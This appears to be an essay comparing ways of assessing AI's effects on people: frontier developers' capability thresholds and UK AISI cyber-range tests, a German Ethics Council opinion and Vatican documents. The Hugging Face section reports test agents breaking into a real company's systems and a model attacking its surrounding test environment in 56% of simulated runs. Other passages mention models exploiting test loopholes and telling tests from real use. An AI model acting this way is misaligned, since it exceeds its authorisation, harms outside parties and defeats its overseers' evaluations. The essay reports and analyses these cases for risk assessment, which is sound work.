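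| Meta | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Stop development |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Further review and mitigation |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |
| Naver | Loss of control, misuse | Do not deploy |

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all have a level called "Critical", but at Microsoft it leads to more review and at Meta it ends development.

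A capability threshold covers only part of a risk assessment because it shows that a model could contribute to a harm, but not how many people would try to use it that way or how often they would succeed. AI developers' policies typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that safety rules in aviation and nuclear power often include.

Some companies instead consider a model's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from models and other technologies that already exist. If every developer does this, small increases can add up to a large one. For example, if developers accept any model that raises the probability of some harm by no more than 5% compared with the best model already available, ten successive releases can raise that probability by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each release stayed within the limit.

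Developers also judge their own results. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for outsiders to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Governments have started to intervene informally. According to the AI safety newsletter *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI at first limited its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" in 2026 because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities.

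### Cyberattacks: a threshold that a model reached

The path from test to safeguard is easiest to follow for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several developers, sometimes before release. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at around 50%, up from under 9% in 2023. OpenAI reported an even faster rise for its own models on one kind of security exercise, from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

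Success on separate tasks does not show that a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long series of steps. An attack on one range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that its ranges lack features of well-defended real networks, such as active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already made a similar advance, so the progress was not limited to one company.

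On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

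Astra scored 100% on an existing benchmark. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and produced working attacks. Whether this amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement.

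The outside evaluator Irregular also found a large improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on "Hard" challenges is 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. Both did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones, so human ratings only roughly predict how difficult a challenge will be for a model.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop a task. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters then have to catch the remaining 8.5%. Suppose these filters miss one request in ten. If their errors are unrelated to the model's, 0.85% of requests get through. If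 the same requests get past both, the figure could be as high as 8.5%. A refusal rate alone doesn't measure how independent the safeguards are.

Developers have less direct evidence about biological weapons than about cyberattacks. OpenAI could watch Astra attack a test system, but nobody can let a novice build a weapon to find out whether a model helps. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help, so they released these models with extra safeguards as a precaution, without first having to show that the models were dangerous. Some of these safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary, especially if the difficulty of obtaining materials would have stopped most novices anyway.

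On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building this imitation of a company network, had not deliberately planted a way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168.

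Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, but they don't give a probability for a real company. AISI had the models' safeguards switched off, no human team defended the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools or human guidance could improve them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

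The test also weakens one reassurance about loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, but GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours. This is evidence about capability on one kind of task and doesn't show any propensity to escape human control.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had listed the main elements of this incident, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, agents that act with little supervision, and models that exploit loopholes to score well on tests. However, they had classified cyberattacks as malicious use, and this attack did not require a malicious user.

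OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. The danger therefore arose in the testing that was meant to measure it. The company planned safeguards for Astra against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. It also simulated the original test, without the usual safeguards, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

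### Probabilities for events without precedent

Nobody has a record of past cases for loss of control, but an assessor can break the event into the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues describe and write:

P(loss of control) = P(capability) × P(propensity, given capability) × P(opportunity, given both)

Each condition is easier to investigate than the whole, but multiplying the factors doesn't remove the uncertainty. If an assessor can only say that each of the three factors lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the result lies anywhere between 0.001 and 0.125, and the expected harm varies by the same factor of 125. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, and they don't give a figure.

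Testing narrows the range only slowly. If a model behaves well in all of n independent tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 tests without a problem, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 incidents in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when models can distinguish tests from real use.

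Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. The AI Act's computing threshold shows how an early rule can become outdated, because it doesn't count the computing power a model uses when it answers, and developers increasingly improve their models by using more of it. The UN's scientific panel, however, warned in July 2026 that clear evidence may come too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

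The 2026 edition aims to reduce the dilemma without telling governments when to act. It sets out what researchers know and where evidence is missing, and describes measures that don't depend on an exact probability. If-then commitments postpone the most burdensome restrictions until a test gives a reason for them. Developers can layer several safeguards in case one fails. Societies can also prepare to absorb and recover from incidents, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure.

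If-then commitments work only if the warning comes before the harm. AISI's wrong prediction about Zero Energy shows that even specialists can misjudge how much time they have, so thresholds need a safety margin. Sceptics can object that much of the evidence for loss of control comes from artificial experiments. How a model behaves when told to succeed "at all costs" may reveal little about normal use, and Bengio and colleagues accept that laboratory behaviour may not carry over to real settings. The Hugging Face incident weakens this objection, because the agents broke into a real company's systems. But it doesn't settle the dispute, since OpenAI contained the problem and resumed its work.

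### Human autonomy as one risk among eight

The 2026 edition comes closest to an anthropological assessment in its chapter on autonomy, which begins with a short account of the person. Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as a capacity for self-rule that includes authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own and not the result of manipulation, and agency is the ability and freedom to act on them. Both depend on competences such as understanding, planning and self-regulation.

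Most of the studies they cite are about competence. In one, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with AI support. This is the same loss of practice as in the triage nurse example, measured in a real workplace. Another study, with 666 participants, linked heavier use of AI tools to lower scores for critical thinking. That evidence is weaker, because the participants assessed themselves and people less inclined to think critically may use AI more.

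In an experiment on automation bias, 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The most direct evidence on authenticity comes from a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions in its output, both in their text and in their own views.

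Treating loss of autonomy as a risk gives ministers findings they can compare with other evidence, and gives employers practical suggestions, such as "reliance drills" to check whether staff depend too much on AI. This approach also discourages exaggeration. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI companions and loneliness mixed, and consider it highly speculative that many individual losses of autonomy could add up to a wider social breakdown.

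But this narrows the concern. The definition includes authenticity, while the studies mostly measure performance, so a reader is likely to remember the 6%. The report discusses relationships largely in terms of rates of unhealthy attachment. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, or roughly a million people if there are 700 million users. This figure helps a health service plan, but it gives little information about what the other 99.85% gain or lose when they confide in a machine. The report treats responsibility mainly as a question of who is liable for damages.

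Developers also set no threshold for harm to human autonomy. Of the twelve developers' policies that Bengio and colleagues compare, three cover manipulation, and none covers loss of skill or judgement. The usual procedure is badly suited to these effects because it tests what a model can do, often before release. People lose skills gradually, through their own habits, and even a fairly weak model can contribute to this. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that layered safeguards may be less effective against systemic risks than against accidents and misuse. The UN panel gives the subject more prominence by making "cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety" one of the seven domains in its preliminary report.

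Bengio and colleagues also point out that people often delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so making them work without it would reduce the benefits and go against what they want. An anthropological assessor cannot dismiss that choice, since deciding what to delegate is itself an exercise of autonomy. A clinician may reasonably give up a skill to have more time for patients, or may lose it without deciding to. A test of tumour detection would give the same result in both cases, and researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI that they could use to distinguish them.

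## The German Ethics Council: does AI widen or narrow human authorship?

The German Ethics Council, which advises Germany's parliament and government, first settled what it meant by human action and responsibility and then examined how AI affects them, the reverse of the order in the International AI Safety Report. In 2020, the president of the German parliament had asked the Council for an opinion on the relationship between humans and machines. The executive summary is available in English as *Humans and Machines* (2023). The full German text, *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), is about 400 pages long and was published under the Council's German name, Deutscher Ethikrat.

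The Council's members included doctors, lawyers, philosophers and several theologians, one of them a regional bishop, but their argument, unlike the Vatican's account of the person, doesn't depend on religious doctrine. According to Armin Grunwald, a member, in Helmholtz's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Council argues that human beings act consciously, with intentions and freedom, and derives rules for AI from that.

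### From intelligence to responsibility

The Council begins with the word "intelligence", which it considers a metaphor when applied to machines. Narrow AI simulates a human ability in one domain and broad AI does so in many, so the two differ in degree. Strong AI would have mental states, insight and emotions, and in the Council's view even a perfect simulation of human thinking would not amount to having them.

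Reason requires more than intelligence. Theoretical reason aims at knowledge, and here the Council sees some parallels with AI, which also processes information and draws conclusions. Practical reason aims at acting responsibly over a whole life. It has eight components, including empathy, impulse control, and the abilities to weigh conflicting values and to justify a decision. The Council argues that these work only together and in a living body. In one of its examples, a computer retrieves a stored item, but what a person remembers or forgets at a given moment depends on their bodily state and the people around them.

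The Council then defines action as behaviour that is purposive, intentional and controlled. Software has no intentions of its own, so on this definition it doesn't act, however much it changes the world. It therefore cannot bear moral responsibility, which falls to the people who build, sell and use it.

The German Ethics Council analyses responsibility as a relation with five places: who is responsible, to whom, before which authority, for what, and under which norm. A radiologist, for example, answers to a patient, before a court, for a diagnosis, under the standards of the profession. If a program produces the diagnosis, the other four places are still filled, but the first is empty unless a person fills it.

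The most disputable premise is that machines have no intentions. The Council supports it with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room". In the Council's version, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives numbered questions in Chinese and finds the matching answers in a table. Whoever compiled the table understands Chinese, but neither the person nor the room as a whole does. This describes a lookup table better than a language model, which learns its responses in training, without anyone having written them in advance. A functionalist could also accept the example and still believe that some future system will understand what it says. In its more cautious passages, the Council denies understanding to the AI systems that existed in 2023 and calls it "questionable" whether complex machines could ever have a practice guided by reasons.

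### The test, and for whom

Human authorship, the ability to act for reasons and to answer for what one does, links this philosophy to the applications. The Council traces this ability to people's common experience of seeing themselves and others as the originators of events. The Council therefore asks, whenever people delegate a task to a machine, whether doing so expands or diminishes human authorship, and for whom.

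Delegation is not wrong in itself, and managers exercise their own authorship when they decide to automate a task. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat, the main ethical question is how that decision affects other people, above all those whom the system assesses. The same program may increase a manager's control while reducing a claimant's.

Authorship can also shrink without anyone intending it. People become dependent on systems, adapt their behaviour to what software expects, and lose older ways of doing things, for example when they need a smartphone to take part in some activity. The Council concedes that such changes are hard to prove and that people may discover them too late to reverse them. Critics risk being called enemies of technology if they warn early and being accused of playing down the danger if they wait. This is similar to Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma", but here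 the harm is a slow change in habits that may never produce an incident that makes it obvious.

The Council offers no method for combining one group's gain and another's loss into a single score, so two assessors can agree on all the facts and still reach different verdicts. It does insist that more options for some must not leave disadvantaged groups worse off.

The Council is firmer about replacing people completely, which it rules out wherever an activity's purpose requires a personal encounter. Its press release quotes its chair, Alena Buyx, as saying that "AI must not be used to replace people" (German Ethics Council, 2023). In the opinion itself, the Council is less strict, since it accepts the replacement of individual tasks and sometimes demands it.

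### Medicine: mammograms and brain scans

About 71,400 people in Germany develop breast cancer each year. Radiologists look for early signs on mammograms, but earlier detection software didn't help them because it produced too many false positives. The Deutscher Ethikrat cites international studies in which newer AI reduced false positives by 5.7% in the United States and 1.2% in Britain.

Earlier detection gives patients more options, because surgeons can remove some tumours only before they spread. Doctors spend less time on monotonous work and ideally have more time to explain results. But the Council warns of lost skills and automation bias, and some patients fear that doctors will see only their data.

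The Council concludes that if careful studies prove an AI application superior to conventional treatment, all relevant patient groups must have access to it. It also calls for training to counter the loss of skills, and rejects fully replacing doctors, even where staff are scarce. In Computer & Automation's *Ethics Council warns*, Daniel Abbou, managing director of Germany's AI association, complained that the Council had paid too little attention to AI's positive effects and ignored what AI could do about the shortage of skilled workers. For medicine, the complaint is only partly fair, because the Council did consider the shortage there.

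A risk assessor would want better figures. The Council doesn't report how many cancers the programs missed in these studies, or what the percentages are based on. If a programme screened 100,000 women and 3,000 of them had false alarms, a fall of 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 fewer false alarms, while a fall of 1.2% would mean only 36 fewer. The duty to offer superior AI to everyone depends on this kind of evidence.

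The Council's other radiology example is a device that detects bleeding in the brain and reports only "yes" or "no". The Council considers it useful as a second opinion but wants it to show more, such as the probability of a bleed, its location and possible causes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 of 2,000 scans show a bleed, and the device flags 95 of these but also 190 of the other 1,900. Only one "yes" in three is then correct, which a doctor can't tell from a "yes" alone. A risk assessor would treat misplaced trust in the device as a source of error. The Council also worries that the device will gradually take over the diagnosis while the doctor remains formally responsible for it.

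### Schools: the members disagree

The Council understands education as learning to judge and to take responsibility, which involves relationships with other people as well as the transfer of knowledge. It has few objections to tutoring software that takes over a narrow part of teaching and demonstrably improves pupils' skills. The more of a teacher's work a system replaces, the more rigorously it has to be evaluated. Fully replacing teachers contradicts the Council's concept of education.

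The hardest case was software that uses video or audio from the classroom to monitor pupils' attention and emotions. Its supporters hope to improve teaching. The members doubted that the technology of the time could measure attention and emotion reliably and without bias, and agreed that its use did not seem justifiable. Some remained open to future monitoring if researchers could show that it improved learning and if its effects on privacy and autonomy were acceptable. Others considered the consequences for privacy, autonomy and justice unacceptable in general and wanted a ban on attention monitoring in schools.

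The first group reasoned much as a risk assessor would. If a system checks each of 25 pupils once a minute during a 45-minute lesson and is wrong 5% of the time, it makes about 56 mistakes in 1,125 judgements. A teacher may then wrongly conclude that a quiet child is bored. An assessor can measure these mistakes, compare them with any gain in learning, and reconsider when the error rate falls.

For the second group, a lower error rate would not be enough. A pupil who knows that a camera is scoring her attention may learn to look attentive rather than to direct her attention, and a more accurate camera might increase the pressure to do so. The Council describes a related "chilling effect", in which people change their behaviour because they believe someone is observing or analysing them.

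The AI Act's ban has since largely settled the dispute over emotion recognition in the stricter members' favour. The dispute also shows the limits of a shared account of the human being, because members who all used the concept of authorship still disagreed about whether enough evidence could ever justify the cameras.

### Online platforms and job centres

In public communication, people have already delegated a great deal to algorithms, which choose almost everything that users see on large platforms. This helps users find information quickly, but the software determines what is relevant before they can consider the alternatives. The German Ethics Council recommends that platforms also offer content without personalised selection, and let users choose the selection criteria and opt to see views opposed to their own.

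Content moderation shows that AI can widen authorship for some people while narrowing it for others. Human moderators often work in precarious conditions, see executions and child abuse, and may have only seconds to judge a post. Software can spare them some of this. But it often misunderstands the cultural and social context, and legal incentives encourage platforms to delete too much, so automation that helps moderators may also silence people whose posts are lawful.

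All members wanted dominant platforms to protect pluralism and minorities, but they again disagreed, with only some wanting to extend the media-law rules on plurality, neutrality and objectivity to news services on platforms. The Council acknowledges that the evidence on filter bubbles and similar effects is sometimes unclear or contradictory, but takes these effects seriously because they may damage processes that democracy depends on. A risk assessor would probably ask for an estimate of the effects before recommending new duties, or at least a count of the lawful posts that stricter moderation removes.

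In public administration, the Council discusses AMAS, an Austrian system that predicts jobseekers' chances of returning to work. Critics said the system put restrictive fiscal policy ahead of individual need. The Council says that a conversation about what a person needs can help them feel able to change their own situation, and that without it even material help may have little lasting effect. It therefore recommends that software not replace the joint assessment by professional and client.

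It also suggests examining whether officials should have to give reasons when they follow the software's recommendation, instead of when they depart from it. At a busy job centre, where agreeing with the program is normally quickest, this would remove one incentive to agree without thinking.

A risk assessment of such a system would compare its errors for women and men, or for older and younger jobseekers, and might find discrimination that a friendly conversation conceals. It should also check whether the forecasts are self-fulfilling. If an office gives less training to people with poor forecasts, fewer of them will find work, and the next set of data will seem to confirm the forecasts. Better data can reduce both problems, but even a perfectly accurate forecast would not settle whether the office should spend more or less on the people with the worst prospects. The Council's test doesn't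 settle that question either, though it does require the office to explain how its decision affects the people ranked lowest.

### The test applied to agents

The German Ethics Council wrote *Humans and Machines* (2023) before AI agents could work for hours or days with little supervision. The opinion's web page still offers the original text, but the Council returned to the opinion at an online event in June 2024. According to its announcement (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024), the event was about AI-generated images in politics, in a year of European, American and German state elections.

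AI agents make it harder to claim that machines do not act. The Hugging Face break-in is hard to describe without verbs of action. The Council anticipated part of this problem. It discusses the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that a system without intentions can be a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, but that it cannot be responsible. The Council acknowledges that such theories can conflict with its own, but the practical result for responsibility is much the same under both. Operators who deliberately deploy a system have accepted that control will be spread across people and machines, so they can be responsible for what follows. On this view, OpenAI is responsible for the break-in even if nobody there wanted it.

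The Council's main safeguard is harder to apply. It requires that any technical process end with a person who has the power to decide and is able and obliged to take responsibility. This works for a diagnosis, where the doctor can reject the program's suggestion before treatment starts. It works less well for an agent that runs for more than a day, as GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's hardest cyber range. At one step a minute, a 40-hour run has 2,400 steps, and a supervisor who spent 30 seconds on each would need 20 hours. A person who looked only at the end might find the damage already done. To keep the safeguard, operators would have to decide in advance which steps need approval and limit what the agent can access between approvals.

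Agents can also widen authorship considerably. Someone who can't program may use one to build a tool they have wanted for years, and they can reasonably call the result theirs. Whether they can also take responsibility for it depends on how much of it they understand.

### Whose idea of the human?

The most general objection is that an assessment of this kind rests on a contested idea of "the human". In a 2026 article, Battaglia analyses two ideas of the human that AI ethics and environmental ethics take for granted. One treats human beings as the purpose of nature, as if everything else existed for their sake. The other defines them by moral agency, the capacity to be responsible for what they do. People can also appeal to "the human" either to justify an action or to expose it as an injustice. Battaglia criticises Kantian ethics and the European approach to AI, not the Council in particular,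 but the Council's emphasis on reason, freedom and responsibility clearly reflects the second idea.

The authorship test gives no weight to animals. If a farm used AI to keep more hens in less space, an assessor could ask how the system affected the farmer's judgement, but the test would not count its effect on the hens. Kant's objection to animal cruelty has a similar gap, because he condemned cruelty for corrupting the cruel person's character, not for wronging the animal.

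Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and philosopher, gives the objection a historical basis. In a 2003 essay, she argues that European thinkers from the Renaissance onwards presented one kind of person, the rational and self-governing European man, as if he were the human being as such. Europeans judged Indigenous people in the Americas and enslaved Africans against this figure, whom she calls "Man", and used their supposed lack of reason to justify conquest and slavery. Reason and self-government are also central to authorship. The Council attributes both to everyone, but so did many earlier declarations whose writers excluded some people in practice.

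The greater danger today is probably that an ethics council will notice some people's authorship more than others', rather than that it will deny somebody's humanity. The German Ethics Council devotes a recommendation to doctors' loss of skill. It describes content moderators' working conditions with sympathy, but none of its ten recommendations on public communication deals with them.

One reply is to assume less about what a human being is. Battaglia draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for whom responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has it if the process that produces their behaviour is their own and can respond to reasons. This account needs no theory of the soul or the lived body, and it privileges no culture. It also shows what was false in the colonial claim, since the people whom Europeans classed as irrational plainly acted for reasons. Much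 of the Council's practical advice would still hold on this account, including its demands that officials give reasons and that a person answer for each decision.

The thin account has drawbacks. Fischer and Ravizza say that "most of us" have guidance control, which leaves out infants and some people with severe dementia, even though AI may affect their care as patients. An assessor would have to protect them by appealing to dignity, which does not depend on ability. Guidance control is also not specific to humans, and Battaglia welcomes the possibility of extending responsibility to artificial agents. If an AI system ever met the two conditions, the Council could no longer rule out machine responsibility by definition. Wynter's objection also still applies, because somebody has to judge who responds to reasons. The Council's proposals to let affected people inspect and contest decisions,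 and to set criteria of fairness democratically, at least give others a say in that judgement.

A second reply is that risk assessors also need an idea of what is good for human beings, because without one they can't list harms or decide how severe each one is. An assessor who counts only the classroom camera's mistakes has assumed that pupils have no interest in being left unobserved. Adding "loss of privacy" to the list corrects this, but it relies on a view of what children need to grow up.

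The objection therefore affects both methods, but it affects the Council's more. Risk assessors can add or remove a harm without redoing the rest of the assessment, whereas the Council's conclusions depend more heavily on one another. Someone who rejects its claim that machines cannot act has to reconsider why responsibility must always return to a person. However, the Council's test is about what happens to people, so an official at a job centre can apply it without knowing whether the software has a mind.

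## The Vatican documents of 2025 and 2026 on AI and the human person

The Catholic Church teaches that human dignity comes from God, who created every human being in his image. Dignity therefore does not depend on any ability, such as acting for reasons, and nobody can lose it. Three Vatican texts apply this teaching to AI. The later two expand on questions that the first treated briefly, and together the three form one assessment that is still developing.

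The first document, *Antiqua et Nova*, is a note of 117 paragraphs that two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. In an article also called *Antiqua et Nova*, the German ethicist Alexander Filipović explains that the note brings together what the pope and various Vatican authorities had already said about AI over several years.

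The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, published the second document, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Humanity, where are you going?"), in March 2026. The third, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is an encyclical, a papal teaching letter of high authority, by Francis's successor, Leo XIV. It begins with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a different kind of city. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The public presentation followed on 25 May. The letter has 245 numbered articles, according to WUCWO, a world union of Catholic women's organisations (*Pope Leo XIV presents his first encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026).

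The treatment of transhumanism, the hope that technology will free people from their biological limits, shows how the emphasis shifted. In 2025 the dicasteries dealt with it in a footnote. The Commission made it a main subject, and Leo placed it in a chapter on technology and dominance, after a discussion of digital power.

### Human intelligence and its product

The two dicasteries begin much as the German Ethics Council did, by denying that "intelligence" means the same thing in people and in machines. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, wanted machines to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The Turing Test also measures only results, since a machine passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a person's. The dicasteries call this view functional and argue that it covers a small part of human intelligence.

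The Vatican documents describe human intelligence as embodied and relational. In their view, body and soul form a single nature, so the mind is not a separate thing housed in the body, and people learn through experiences such as illness, an embrace of reconciliation or a sunset. People also learn with and through others. A friend who knows the right word to say shows a kind of intelligence that exams don't measure.

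Finally, human intelligence seeks truth. The dicasteries follow the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished intellect, the direct grasp of a truth, from reason, the step-by-step work that leads to a judgement. People want to know why things are as they are, even when the answer is of no use to them. AI, by contrast, has no body and learns from large amounts of data. The data include records of human experience, such as descriptions of grief, but on this view a language model has never learned from an experience of its own, such as a loss.

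The dicasteries hold that human dignity doesn't depend on what a person's intelligence can do, so an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person all have full dignity. If people's worth did depend on such abilities, a machine that did the same work better would seem to be worth more than they are, and someone who could no longer do the work would be worth less.

The dicasteries conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. People, including users, therefore remain responsible for it. Anyone who follows an AI system's results is responsible for the power they have delegated to it.

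A product of intelligence can also be intelligent, so the fact that people made AI doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. The Vatican's argument works only if embodiment, relationships and the search for truth are essential to intelligence, which a functionalist would deny. The claim about dignity is much less open to this objection, because someone can accept that a person's worth doesn't depend on ability without holding any view about what machines lack.

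### From the account to the verdicts

*Antiqua et Nova* contains a short procedure for judging an application of AI, in which the assessor examines its ends, its means and the vision of the person built into it. Suppose a warehouse uses software to set the pace of work. The end, quick delivery, is harmless. The means may include constant monitoring, which a risk assessor would also examine for stress and injuries. Ordinary risk assessment does not include the third question, which is whether the software treats the worker as a person with judgement or as a component.

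The dicasteries apply the same account to work. They accept that AI can create jobs and take over dull tasks, but warn that it often makes workers adapt to the machine's speed, monitors them and reduces their skills. They regard work as a way for people to grow, form relationships and share responsibility for the world. They conclude that AI should assist human judgement, not replace it, and that technological progress should not aim to replace more and more human work. A basic income would prevent poverty but would not answer this objection to replacing work, as Tasioulas argued on secular grounds.

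The principle against replacing human work is too broad. Washing machines replaced a lot of human work, and few people want to go back to washing by hand. The dicasteries are grateful for technology that has removed "countless evils", so they can't mean that all replacement is bad. They don't explain how to tell work that helps people grow from work that only wears them out, and the same job can do both.

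The dicasteries distinguish accidental falsehood, such as a chatbot's invented facts, from deliberate deception with deepfakes. Deepfakes can harm the people they depict, but the dicasteries are also concerned about the effect on everyone else once people begin to question everything they see and hear. Counting fakes would miss some of this damage, such as when a voter dismisses a genuine video of a politician taking a bribe. The dicasteries hold that widespread deception "strikes at the core of humanity" because the search for truth is part of human intelligence and people pursue it together. Leo later discussed truth separately in the encyclical, as a common good that is important for democracy.

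The dicasteries object that a few companies control the main applications of AI, which makes it easier to manipulate public opinion for private gain. They link this concentration of power to what Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. People who hold this belief tend to treat dignity as an obstacle whenever it reduces efficiency.

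The dicasteries object to social scoring partly because algorithms can inherit society's prejudices, which better data might correct. They also argue that nobody should use a person's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change, an objection that applies even to a program that makes no errors. Suppose a landlords' association scores 1,000 applicants who once failed to pay rent, and 200 of them would fail again. A crude program refuses all 1,000, while a perfect one refuses only the 200. A risk assessor would consider the perfect program a great improvement. For the dicasteries, the 200 still have a claim to be treated as people who might change, although it is hard to say how much unpaid rent a landlord should accept for that reason.

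The rule for medicine, that decisions about treatment "should never be delegated to AI", is stricter than anything in the AI Act. Under this rule, the invented triage program could advise but not decide, and the hospital would also have to preserve the relationship between nurses and patients. The difficult case would be a program that did better alone than any nurse who used it. The rule would still require the nurse to decide, even if her corrections caused five additional cases of serious harm a year. The dicasteries don't discuss that possibility, and anyone defending the rule would have to explain why those five people should be harmed to uphold it.

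The dicasteries repeat Francis's call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without direct human intervention: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." They argue that such weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement, and that they make war easier to start and could set off an arms race. The second argument is a prediction that a risk assessor could test. The first would hold even if autonomous weapons hit fewer civilians than human soldiers do, because the objection is that nobody judges whether a particular person should die. A critic may reply that the civilians who survive as a result would gladly accept the loss of that human judgement. Leo returned to weapons in the encyclical's last chapter, as part of a wider criticism of the normalisation of war.

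### People who want to be more than human

Posthumanists go further than transhumanists and expect technology to change people so much that the result may no longer count as human. The dicasteries hold that both groups regard the body mostly as an obstacle, and so misunderstand the human person, who is body and soul together.

The International Theological Commission developed this criticism. According to Saveriani's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a summary of the Commission's study, the Commission describes posthumanism as making the boundary between human and machine completely fluid, and finds that both movements often share a negative judgement of the human condition as it is. The Commission responds that human life is a vocation, something a person receives and responds to. An article by Piro expresses this position in its headline, *The International Theological Commission (ITC): Humanity's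 future lies in relationship, not technology*.

The Commission's strongest warning, as reported in *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God* (Mares, 2026), is that people who place total trust in technology may exchange the living God for a "virtual God". The dicasteries had already called this idolatry and added that people who worship something they made end up enslaved to it. A reader without religious belief can still accept the more modest point that someone who treats a system's answers as coming from a higher authority will be less inclined to check them, and may forget that a company chose how the system was trained.

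The criticism of transhumanism is fair to people who despise bodily life, but it also applies to others. A woman who wants a brain implant to restore her failing memory also judges part of the human condition negatively, yet the Church supports medicine and would probably not object to her implant. If the same device gave her a better memory than she had at twenty, it would be harder to tell healing from enhancement, and a positive view of the body isn't enough to distinguish them.

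The Vatican texts matter for the assessment of AI because they address what developers are trying to achieve. A company's safety policy sets out what its models must not do, but it rarely addresses the hope that machines will one day succeed human beings, even if some of the people building them hold it. Someone who regards humanity as an early stage of intelligence may not consider handing over control a loss. The Vatican texts bring that hope into the assessment by examining the view of the human person behind a technology.

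### What Leo XIV asks of governments and companies

In the encyclical, Leo XIV calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and makes practical requests for legal frameworks, independent oversight and a slower pace. Governments could adopt all three solely because of AI's risks, but the requests also follow from the account of the person. A government's reasons for adopting them would affect how it applied them.

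The case for law begins with equal dignity. People with no bargaining power, such as a jobseeker or a patient, have the same dignity as the company whose software judges them. A market gives companies much less reason to respect people who can't leave than customers who can. *Antiqua et Nova* had already called for regulation that holds every legal entity accountable for its use of AI and all the consequences.

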